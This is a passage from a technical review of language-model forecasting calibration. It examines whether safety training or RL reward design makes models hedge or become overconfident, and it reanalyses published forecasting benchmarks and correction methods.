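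Prompts that ask a model to question its confidence could have a similar effect, although they don't always make it more cautious. In another sample answer from Halawi and colleagues, the model estimated the chance that Israel would carry out and acknowledge a deadly attack on Iran before 2024. It began at 20%, wrote that this might be too confident, and then moved to 15%, further from 50%. In a test by Cho and Koshiyama, a warning that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate from 49.5 to 46.0. A prompt can evidently move forecasts by a few points, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause of o3's hedging, because Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt mostly failed to fix it.

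The last possibility is that models hedge because they lack skill. A model that doesn't understand how decisive a piece of evidence is will adjust its forecast too little. In the McCarthy case, a reader suspected confusion about dates, which would be an example. If lack of skill is the main cause, hedging should fade as models get better at reasoning, even if developers keep training them to be harmless.

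The moderated training examples and the prompt are more convincing explanations for the McCarthy answer than safety training, because the researchers documented both. Neither applies to o3, whose hedging could come from RLHF, its training text or a later stage of training. The evidence so far doesn't show which.

### Sensitive and neutral subjects

Harmlessness training mostly covers sensitive subjects such as violence, death and accusations against named people. If it causes hedging, models should hedge more on questions about wars than about sport. The published examples don't fit this prediction well. o3's clearest hedge was about a swimming record, while the forecast about a deadly attack on Iran moved away from 50%.

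Halawi and colleagues' test scores by subject allow a rough check (accuracy is again the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%).

| Subject | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | System's accuracy | Crowd's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and recreation | 0.221 | 0.146 | 62.4% | 76.9% |
| Economics and business | 0.198 | 0.147 | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| Security and defence | 0.174 | 0.129 | 71.0% | 78.4% |
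| Education and research | 0.163 | 0.129 | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| Politics and governance | 0.172 | 0.145 | 72.6% | 78.2% |
| Healthcare and biology | 0.074 | 0.063 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Sports | 0.175 | 0.171 | 73.0% | 73.1% |

The system fell furthest behind the crowd on arts and recreation, which is rarely a sensitive subject. It lagged slightly less on security and defence than on economics. In all three subjects, it gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance much more often than the crowd did, so a lack of information or skill could explain most of the gap.

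Healthcare looks more like hedging, because the system was on the right side more often than the crowd and still had a worse Brier score. But education shows the same pattern. The standard errors also imply only about 30 forecasts in each of these two subjects, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the subject scores.

A better test would fit one slope to a model's forecasts on sensitive questions and another to its forecasts on neutral ones. If harmlessness training causes hedging, the slope should be larger for the sensitive questions. The two sets would have to be similar in difficulty and in how often the answer is Yes, since questions about wars and disasters mostly resolve No and the news about them is often unreliable. Harmlessness training could also move some forecasts away from 50%, which wouldn't look like hedging. For example, a model that is reluctant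 to suggest that a named politician will go to prison might say 5% when the evidence supports 30%.

### An experiment that would settle it

The cleanest test would turn one pretrained model into two assistants. Both would get the same instruction tuning and helpfulness training. One would also get harmlessness training, while the other would get an equal amount of extra helpfulness training, so the amount of training couldn't explain any difference between them. Researchers would repeat the process several times, because two runs of the same training can produce somewhat different models.

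They would then give both assistants the same articles and the same questions about future events, and ask for a written probability. They should score each forecast separately, because averaging forecasts can make them look hedged. They should also keep answers of exactly 50% in the data. The pretrained model should forecast too, with a few sample forecasts in its prompt to show it the format. Those samples would have to include probabilities near 0% and 100%, or they might teach it to hedge.

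Each question should appear in several wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on how the question was worded than the base version's did, so a difference that appears with one wording might disappear with another. Only some versions of the prompt should include a request for the model to check its confidence.

The possible causes predict different results:

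| Main cause | Pretrained model | Assistant without harmlessness training | Assistant with harmlessness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training | Doesn't hedge | Doesn't hedge | Hedges |
| RLHF in general | Doesn't hedge | Hedges | Hedges |
| Habits from the training text | Hedges | Hedges | Hedges |
| Prompts that question confidence | Hedges only with those prompts | Hedges only with those prompts | Hedges only with those prompts |

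The researchers could see straight away whether one assistant gave more moderate forecasts than the other. They would need the outcomes to tell whether those forecasts were too moderate, because harmlessness training might have corrected overconfidence rather than caused hedging.

If harmlessness training divides a model's log-odds by the square root of 3, it would raise the average Brier score by 0.0073 on questions like those in the earlier worked example. If the two assistants differed in no other way, about 400 resolved questions would give an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. The test would need more questions if the effect were weaker or if there were also random differences between the assistants. Comparing sensitive with neutral questions would require even more.

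One such experiment would show only what one developer's training does to one model. Post-training moved the Qwen and Llama models in opposite directions, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with at least one other model family before attributing the hedging to harmlessness training in general.

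## How training on resolved questions changes the spread of forecasts

Standard post-training doesn't score the probabilities a chat model gives for future events, but researchers can add a stage that does. They collect questions that have already resolved, have the model forecast each one from information available before it resolved, and reward the forecasts that score well. One step in the calculation determines whether this training keeps forecasts close to what the evidence supports or pushes them toward 0% and 100%.

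### Learning from outcomes

Training on resolved questions is reinforcement learning on questions whose outcomes are known. The model answers each question several times, with somewhat different forecasts. The training program scores each forecast against the outcome, often using the negative of the Brier score so that higher is better, and subtracts the average score for that question. It then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

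Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction in which training moves the forecasts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that with G forecasts per question, the subtraction multiplies the average adjustment by 1 − 1/G, so with four forecasts the adjustment is a quarter smaller.

### A plain Brier reward settles at the right probability

Suppose a model's forecasts for a question all lie close to p, while the evidence supports q. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − p)², which improves at a rate of 2(1 − p) as the forecast rises. If it doesn't happen, the reward is −p², which worsens at a rate of 2p. The event happens with probability q, so the average push on the forecast is

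q × 2(1 − p) − (1 − q) × 2p = 2(q − p).

Training on resolved questions raises forecasts that are below the probability the evidence supports, lowers those that are above it, and leaves those that match it unchanged. If the evidence supports 85%, for example, training raises a forecast of 60% and lowers a forecast of 99%, so it corrects both hedging and overconfidence. A single outcome doesn't reveal the probability the evidence supports, so these effects are averages over many questions with similar evidence.

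### Dividing by the standard deviation removes the stopping point

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for training reasoning models, subtracts the group's average from each score and then normally divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This division helps keep training stable, but it also changes the training objective.

If the forecasts have a small standard deviation s, their rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − p)s when the event happens and 2ps when it doesn't. Dividing the two pushes by these amounts leaves 1/s upward and 1/s downward. The average push becomes

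(q − (1 − q))/s = (2q − 1)/s.

The direction in which training moves the forecast p does not depend on p itself. Training raises the forecast whenever q is above 50%, however high the forecast already is, and lowers it whenever q is below 50%.

Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the model gives two forecasts, 68% and 72%. The table shows how the 72% forecast performs relative to the average of the two.

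| Outcome | How often | Plain Brier reward | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | +0.012 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −0.028 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.4 |

With the plain reward, the larger loss exactly offsets the more frequent gain, but with the division, the higher forecast scores 0.4 higher on average. If the two forecasts were 88% and 92%, the plain reward would favour 88%, while the division would still favour 92% by 0.4.

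When forecasts are closely spaced, dividing by the standard deviation turns the Brier score into an improper score. The push on the forecast becomes proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the event's true probability. A penalty equal to the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome gives the same push, and it encourages exaggeration. The division has the same effect on the log score. It does no harm on a maths problem with one right answer, because q is then 0 or 1 and certainty is the correct goal.

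The result depends on the forecasts being close together. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the bias is negligible when a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and appears as they gather on one side of 50%. Ye and colleagues give a formula for the probability that training pushes the model towards. It divides each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

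For closely spaced yes-no forecasts, the formula amounts to adding the log-odds of the current forecast to the log-odds that the evidence supports. A model that correctly forecasts 70% therefore gets a target of 84.5%, the same as extremizing its forecast with a slope of 2. When it reaches 84.5%, the target moves to 92.7%, and it keeps moving toward certainty as the forecast rises. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

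Bereket and Leskovec checked this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. Their very simple model could forecast any whole percentage from 1% to 99%, and they rewarded it with the log score. With the division, it eventually forecast 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its forecasts missed the observed frequencies by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points without the division. Both versions were on the right side of 50% about 75% of the time.

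Statistical extremizing is much less destructive because it keeps forecasts in order, so a 60% forecast stays below a 90% one. In the simulation, the division erased such differences, so the forecasts lost resolution as well as calibration. In random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the event that happened had the higher forecast 82% of the time without the division and 75% with it (counting ties as half).

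### Turtel and colleagues' experiment

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem with real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, on 10,000 yes-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model made four forecasts per question, and the reward was the negative Brier score.

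The researchers trained the model on each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February. They used o3 to look for headlines that revealed later information, and removed the affected questions.

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and answered 0.000. Elsewhere it wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", although a probability of 1 makes no allowance for having missed something.

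The researchers then removed the division and changed nothing else in the method. Only 7.9% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. However, some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish.

In a larger run, the researchers added about 100,000 questions that a language model had generated, mostly from sources such as news articles. They also added guardrails that removed reward for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. The share of forecasts in the outermost tenths of the probability scale rose from 7.9% to 13.1%. Because both the data and the guardrails changed, the increase can't be attributed to either one. A forecaster who learns more should use the ends of the scale more often, so the increase isn't necessarily a bad sign.

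Turtel and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the treatment of large errors. An overconfident forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, but the division removes this difference in size. This agrees with the table above, where a gain of 0.012 and a loss of 0.028 both become 1. The derivation also shows that the distortion already affects forecasts at 70% and continues until they reach certainty. Training made only one pass through 10,000 questions, which probably explains why most of the forecasts hadn't reached 0% or 100%.

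### Whether the forecasts improved

Standard GRPO almost certainly produced overconfident forecasts. It put 39.3% of them below 10% or above 90%, and a calibrated forecaster with that share would have an average Brier score of 0.187 or lower. This is because a calibrated forecaster's average score is the average of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.09 in those two ranges and 0.25 elsewhere. The most accurate of Turtel and colleagues' models trained on the 10,000 questions used a different method and scored 0.199, so the standard GRPO model scored no better than that.

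The most accurate method was ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table compares two models from the larger run with the original model, OpenAI's o1 and the market. An unusable answer counts as 0.25 in the Brier score. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
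|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both accuracy and calibration improved over the original model. The measured calibration error overstates the miscalibration, because with about 126 questions in each group, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.03 by chance. ReMax's lead over o1 was statistically significant, but the lead of GRPO without the division was not. Combining seven forecasts also improved ReMax's results somewhat, independently of its training.

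Better calibration probably accounts for only part of the gain. If the calibration gaps were similar in size across the scale, correcting them would account for about 0.005 of the 0.023 improvement in Brier score for GRPO without the division. Most of the rest would come from better resolution. This estimate is rough because a few large gaps affect the Brier score more than many small ones.

The calibration errors are also unsigned, so they can't be used to tell whether the remaining mistakes were hedging or overconfidence. A simulated betting test provides a little evidence. When the market price was between 40% and 60%, the ReMax model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the price was near 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance. The trained model's disagreements with these extreme prices were evidently not useful, but that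 could reflect hedging, missing information or error.

### The same comparison in other models

Bereket and Leskovec repeated their comparison with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from biology experiments. The model estimated the chance that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes. The average calibration gap was 29 percentage points with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and less than 4 without that division. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68% respectively. They tested standard GRPO after its validation reward had started to fall, so stopping earlier would have given a better result. Two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the standard deviation also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

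Ye and colleagues carried out the test closest to everyday forecasting. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched a news archive itself and forecast each event on several dates. In the prompt, they warned it that "both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you". They compared training with and without the division, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in another.

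On 230 later events, the division worsened the Brier score from 0.673 to 0.763 in the first pair and from 0.687 to 0.779 in the second. This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so on a yes-no question it is twice the usual Brier score. The second pair is the cleaner comparison because in the first, the division also increased the number of unusable answers from 3 to 121, and each of those received the worst possible score. When the researchers compared only usable answers, the division did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right, but it still made both the Brier and log scores significantly worse because the forecasts had become too extreme.

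Ye and colleagues also point out a smaller push toward extreme forecasts in their log-score runs. To avoid infinite penalties, they treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when scoring the outcome. This makes the score slightly improper, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance does best by saying zero.

### Rewards for being right

Many reasoning models learn from rewards that depend only on whether the answer is correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, tested this kind of reward in forecasting. They trained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 questions that other models had written from news articles published up to April 2025. The same method later produced questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. For each question, the model had to give an answer and the probability that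 it was right.

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse, which makes sense because the stated probability had no effect on the reward. Rewarding only an adapted Brier score made the model explore too little on hard questions. Under this score, an answer whose stated probability q matches its chance of being right scores q² on average. Finding an answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores just 0.0025 more than giving any answer a probability of zero. Combining the two rewards and leaving out the division improved calibration, and the improvement carried over to popular benchmarks outside forecasting.

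Training on resolved questions doesn't guarantee calibration, though. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes another 8-billion-parameter forecaster, trained on questions from the same collection, that remained overconfident at ten settings for how randomly it picked its words. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate, from the model's internal activity, the probability that its answer was right. Those estimates were much better calibrated than the probabilities the model gave in its output, so its internal activity contained information about its reliability that the output didn't reflect.

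### What this implies for chat models

These experiments don't imply that every reasoning model trained with standard GRPO will make overconfident forecasts. Standard GRPO pushes stated probabilities toward certainty when training scores them against uncertain outcomes. Training on maths and code doesn't do this, so it could affect a model's election forecasts only indirectly. Chandak and colleagues' result with correctness rewards is more relevant to models trained this way, but it too comes from training on forecasting questions.

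The experiments show that the spread of a model's forecasts can change a great deal with the training objective. Removing one division reduced the share of forecasts in the outermost tenths from 39.3% to 7.9%, with the same starting model and questions. Moderate forecasts therefore needn't reflect a fixed limit on what a model can do. The results don't establish why any particular chat model hedges, and even if training with a plain Brier reward eliminated its hedging, RLHF would still be only one possible cause.

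A direct test of whether this training reduces hedging would start with a chat model that hedges and fit a slope to its single forecasts before and after training with a plain Brier reward. If the training worked, the slope would fall toward 1 on new questions. GLM-4.5-Air would probably be a poor model to start with, because it seems to have been overconfident when forecasting without news, even before its forecasting training began. When Ye and colleagues gave it questions without any news, it scored 0.801, slightly worse than the 0.771 for giving every possible outcome the same probability. The difference could be chance, but taken at face value it means that moving the model's forecasts halfway back to equal probabilities would have improved them.

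## Whether reasoning models and later systems still hedge

Training a model to reason hasn't been enough to stop it from hedging. The clearest written example of a hedge comes from o3, a reasoning model. Tests of later models give mixed results, and some point to overconfidence instead. The tests differ in how much the models knew about recent events, how many forecasts the researchers averaged and what the questions were about.

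### o3 and the swimming record

In the swimming example from Alur and colleagues, o3 estimated about a 0.13% chance each week that someone would break César Cielo's world record, and later lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns.

The question covered 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks. If the record has a 99.87% chance of surviving each week, its chance of surviving the whole period is

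0.9987⁴·³ ≈ 0.994.

Even that is slightly pessimistic. A rate of 0.13% a week means the record would be broken about once every 14 years, and nobody had broken it in that time. The base rate alone therefore supports at least 99.4%.

But a constant weekly rate underestimates the risk in a month that includes the Olympics. Swimmers set records mostly at big meets, because they train to peak for them. A weekly rate of 0.13% adds up to about 6.5% a year. If the Olympic month accounted for a third of the year's risk, the record would have about a 2.2% chance of falling, which supports a forecast of 98% that it stands. If the month accounted for half, the chance would be about 3.3%, which supports 97%.

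The Paris Olympics could therefore justify all of the shading, depending on how close swimmers had recently come to the record. The published excerpt mentions major meets, the training pool in Paris and the risk of a change on Wikipedia, but it gives no race times. Murphy lists a base rate of 99% for ForecastBench questions about whether swimming records will stand. That figure mixes different events and times of year, so 98% for an Olympic month looks reasonable.

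The final cut to 97% is a hedge according to o3's explanation, but it makes little difference to the expected score. If 98% was right, forecasting 97% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001 and the expected log score by 0.002. The AIA Forecaster's correction, which multiplies log-odds by the square root of 3, would turn 97% into 99.8%. That is higher than the 99.4% from the base rate, which doesn't account for the Olympics. However, the system applies the correction to its combined forecast, not to single runs like this one. Alur and colleagues chose the excerpt as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often o3 hedges.

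### KalshiBench and overconfidence without news

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports overconfidence rather than hedging. Nel built KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi, and tested five models on 300 that resolved in October and November 2025. The models received only each question and its detailed description, with no news. They answered yes or no, then gave a number from 0 to 100.

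Nel found that every model was overconfident. The published calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always predicted 40%, the share of questions that resolved Yes.

GPT-5.2's scores are hard to reconcile. It answered 34.7% of the questions wrongly and had a Brier score of 0.433. If it had given every answer 100% confidence, it would have scored 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, for an average of 0.347. To do worse than that with probabilities that match its answers, it would need confidence near 100% when wrong and near 50% when right. But its average confidence was 76.9% when wrong and, based on the overall average, about 82% when right.

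The likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 gave its confidence in its own answer rather than in "yes". The prompt's instructions are to give the model's confidence that the answer is "yes", but they then describe calibration as being correct about 70% of the time when 70% confident. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were 50% or higher. If a model correctly answers No with 90% confidence, scoring that number as a 90% forecast of Yes gives a good forecast a very poor score.

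The published calibration data support this explanation. For GPT-5.2, the "accuracy" figures across all the groups add up to 121 questions. That is the number that resolved Yes, whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. The same mismatch affects the other models to different degrees:

| Model | Answers of No | Numbers below 50% | Published calibration error | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
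| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

If the numbers had been probabilities of Yes, the first two columns should roughly agree. They do so only for Claude.

The last two columns give a fairer comparison because they measure confidence as distance from 50% in either direction. A No with 90% confidence counts the same whether the model wrote 90 or 10. By this measure, four models were still overconfident, by 9 to 16 percentage points. Claude's gap was only 4.5 points, which could be chance, since the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.7 points.

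GPT-5.2 was still clearly overconfident. When it gave more than 90% (about 96% on average), it was wrong 27.7% of the time. But rebuilding its scores from Nel's confidence figures gives a calibration error of about 0.15 instead of 0.395, and a Brier score of about 0.25 (roughly what always saying 50% would get) instead of 0.433.

Claude's calibration error of 0.120 also needs a correction for chance. Even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, 300 questions in ten groups would produce an error of about 0.06 by chance. The errors were spread across the scale. The largest part came from 34 forecasts that averaged about 57%, for events that happened only 35% of the time. Forecasts near both ends of the scale were too extreme. Events that Claude put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and those it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, although there were only 20 of the latter.

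Nel also concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration. The main evidence is that GPT-5.2 ranked last, but that ranking depends on the scoring problem. Qwen3 had a slightly larger gap between confidence and accuracy. The study also compares models from different developers instead of one model at different reasoning settings, so other differences between the models could explain the ranking.

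The finding of overconfidence probably holds for most of the models, but it concerns forecasts made with little evidence. Always answering No would have been right 60% of the time, and the models were right only 64% to 69% of the time. A model can be overconfident when it has almost no information and still give 85% when it is given articles that support 97%.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5

Murphy tested a system that reads the news. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can take up to ten steps to search and look up data, and combines five independent runs. The questions came from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025. For questions from prediction markets, the prompt included the current price.

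Murphy tried Platt scaling on the combined forecasts, with a fitted slope and constant, and found no statistically clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the model's forecasts had been as hedged as o3's seemed to be, a fitted slope should have helped, so the result is some evidence against heavy hedging. Murphy notes that the result doesn't rule out gains on particular kinds of question.

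Platt scaling did help in preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, raising the Brier index by 0.72 points when the system had market prices and by 1.48 points without them. Murphy measures accuracy with this index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. For a system scoring about 70, a gain of 1.48 points lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.081.

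The gain doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 hedged, because Murphy doesn't report the fitted slope. A slope below 1 would mean that the correction had reduced overconfidence, and the constant could have corrected a lean toward Yes or No. The gain may also be overstated. Murphy left out one forecast at a time when fitting the correction, but the same question could appear with several deadlines, so the correction for one forecast could have been fitted to closely related outcomes.

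Some apparent hedging can come from software failures. Murphy's system counts a failed run as a forecast of 50%. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the average drops to 86%, although the model did not hedge in any run. Averaging log-odds instead reduces the drop to about four points. In earlier experiments, Kimi K2.5 often failed to submit forecasts, and in one version of the system it submitted only 6.2% of its market forecasts. If the forecasts that Murphy adjusted with Platt scaling included such failures, the scaling could have been correcting for them.

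The system's software also hedges by raising any submitted forecast below 2% to 2% and lowering any above 98% to 98%. For runs that hit the time limit, the bounds are 5% and 95%. As with other caution near 0% and 100%, these bounds barely affect the Brier score but do more harm to the log score. A later calibration step can push the combined forecast past 98% again, so a slope above 1 might partly undo the software's limits.

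Murphy writes that the model tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. But a simple statistical method, not the language model, makes the DBnomics forecasts from similar past data, so their underconfidence isn't evidence that the language model hedges. Murphy chose this method after finding that the language model struggled with seasonal patterns such as temperature.

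Another of Murphy's experiments counts against the idea that models always give evidence too little weight. Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. Murphy turned each pair of ratings into a change in log-odds and added up the changes. On 80 questions, the forecasts were best when Murphy multiplied the changes by 0.35 or less. Without this reduction, the ratings moved the forecasts much too far, perhaps because different searches kept turning up the same evidence. Murphy chose and tested the multipliers on the same questions, and even the best version was less accurate than the model's ordinary forecasts.

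### The same correction on GPT-5.1

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* is more directly comparable to the AIA Forecaster because two members of Bridgewater's AI lab led the work and used the same correction. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a search tool, with prediction market sites blocked, and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. The correction, which multiplies the log-odds by the square root of 3, had improved the AIA Forecaster's scores, but it worsened GPT-5.1's Brier score by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

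Yuan and colleagues appear to have applied the correction to single runs. Their description at one point refers to an average of several runs, but the uncorrected score of 0.1517 matches the score for single forecasts, while the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Their result is therefore close to the single-run test that the AIA results lacked.

The result is evidence against heavy hedging but not mild hedging. Raising 70% to 81% improves the score only if those events happen more than about 76% of the time, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.3. If the right slope for GPT-5.1's forecasts were only 1.2, correcting them with a slope of 1.73 would overshoot and make them worse. Yuan and colleagues don't test whether the small difference between the corrected and uncorrected scores could be due to chance.

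They also tried a correction in the other direction, James-Stein shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward their common average. It improved the Brier score by 0.88%. For each question, another model had written related ones, such as the opposite event, alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the event. The shrinkage moved each forecast toward the average of its group of about seven questions, and moved it further when repeated runs disagreed more. Because the forecasts moved toward their group averages rather than toward 50%, the improvement isn't evidence of overconfidence.

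Other versions of the shrinkage had similarly small effects. Pulling every forecast toward 0% improved the score by 1.21%, which suggests GPT-5.1's probabilities were slightly too high overall. Shrinking the log-odds toward the group average made the score 2.31% worse.

The groups of related questions also allow a check for hedging that doesn't depend on outcomes. Suppose exactly one of four candidates will win, and their chances are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. A forecaster who divides all the log-odds by the square root of 3 would say 62%, 22%, 22% and 22%, which add up to 128%. GPT-5.1's forecasts for such sets typically missed 100% by about 47 percentage points. Stretching the forecasts reduced the average squared error by only 5%, but it should have removed most of the error if hedging of this size had been the main cause.

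Noise explains much of the inconsistency better than hedging does. When Yuan and colleagues asked about an event and its opposite, the two forecasts typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error for these pairs by 76%. Averaging wouldn't remove consistent hedging, and a pull toward 50% wouldn't move these sums away from 100%.

Yuan and colleagues' main method was to train a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, using related questions and GPT-5.1's reasoning. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, when the model saw only the questions and probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7%. That version had learned from real outcomes, so it could have moved forecasts closer to 0% or 100% if that had helped. But it did no better than a simple calculation that made the smallest changes needed for related forecasts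 to be consistent, which improved the score by 2.8%. So there was probably little hedging left to correct, although part of the training discouraged large changes.

GPT-5.1's prompt described the scoring as rewarding precision and penalising overconfidence, but didn't warn against hedging. If the prompt had any effect, it should have made the forecasts more moderate, so it is more notable that extremizing failed.

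### Near-parity with expert forecasters

Competitions with human experts are a less direct test. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasting bots. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions. Metaculus compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

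The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.247). The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 points for the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The score on yes-or-no questions is 100 times the difference in log score, so 1.25 points correspond to a log score difference of 0.0125.

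The bots and the professionals could tie even if both hedge. In the earlier worked set of questions, dividing all the log-odds by the square root of 3 lowered the log score by 0.037, or 3.7 points on the FutureEval scale. If both teams hedged by that much, both would lose 3.7 points and the difference between their scores would stay the same. The bots could also hedge more than the professionals and still tie if they were better at telling which events will happen.

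The same applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report of likely parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median forecast in the AIA tests, so a system can match superforecasters and still be too moderate.

In FutureEval, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed in how much reasoning the model did, and the version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 at the high setting and 4.6 at the standard one. The pairs all answered the same questions, so the eight results aren't fully independent. Still, a log-based score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If extra reasoning had made the bots badly overconfident, as Nel suggests, these scores should have fallen. The improvement could have come from less hedging, better use of the news or both.

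The standard prompt for these bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. On a question about whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, this pushes the forecast toward 0% rather than toward 50%. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so the advice should often have helped. A bot with this prompt might hedge less than the same model would without it.

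Rankings against the general public are even weaker evidence about hedging, because a bot's standing depends heavily on who else took part. Metaculus reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 humans in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions.

Some human experts expect overconfidence to be the harder problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who thought the last improvements would be very hard for AI because they require excellent calibration and "restraint (knowing when not to be confident)". This is an expectation rather than a measurement, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how AI compares with them.

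### Why the results disagree

The studies changed several things at once:

| Study | Model | News search | Market prices given | Forecasts corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | o3 | Yes | On market questions | Combination of ten runs | Extremizing helped |
| Nel | Five models | No | No | None | Most overconfident |
| Murphy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | On market questions | Combination of five runs | No clear gain from Platt scaling |
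| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Yes | No | Single runs | Extremizing hurt |

The newest model in the table is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later ones may behave differently.

Search could explain much of the contrast between o3 and the models in KalshiBench. Suppose a share price was $60 in a model's training data but has since risen to $110. If asked whether the price will be above $100 next week, the model may be overconfident and give a probability near zero. With a search tool, the same model would find the current price and might then give 80%, which would be underconfident.

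In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on live prediction markets without showing it market prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the forecasts without search were much too confident for how often they were right. The system's square-root-of-3 correction, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, may have contributed if it was applied as usual. Such a correction helps when forecasts come from good evidence but can make them much worse when the evidence is out of date.

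Averaging probably explains part of the difference between o3 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's single runs were typically about ten points away from their average, compared with six or seven for o3. Near 50%, the correction multiplies these random differences by 1.73 and their squares by 3. A mean squared difference of 0.01 becomes 0.03, which worsens the Brier score by 0.02, more than three times the improvement that the correction gave o3's averages. Near 0% and 100% the effect is weaker or reversed, so the overall effect depends on where the noisy forecasts were. Averaging first removes most of the noise, so the correction might have improved GPT-5.1's ten-run averages even though it didn't improve its single runs.

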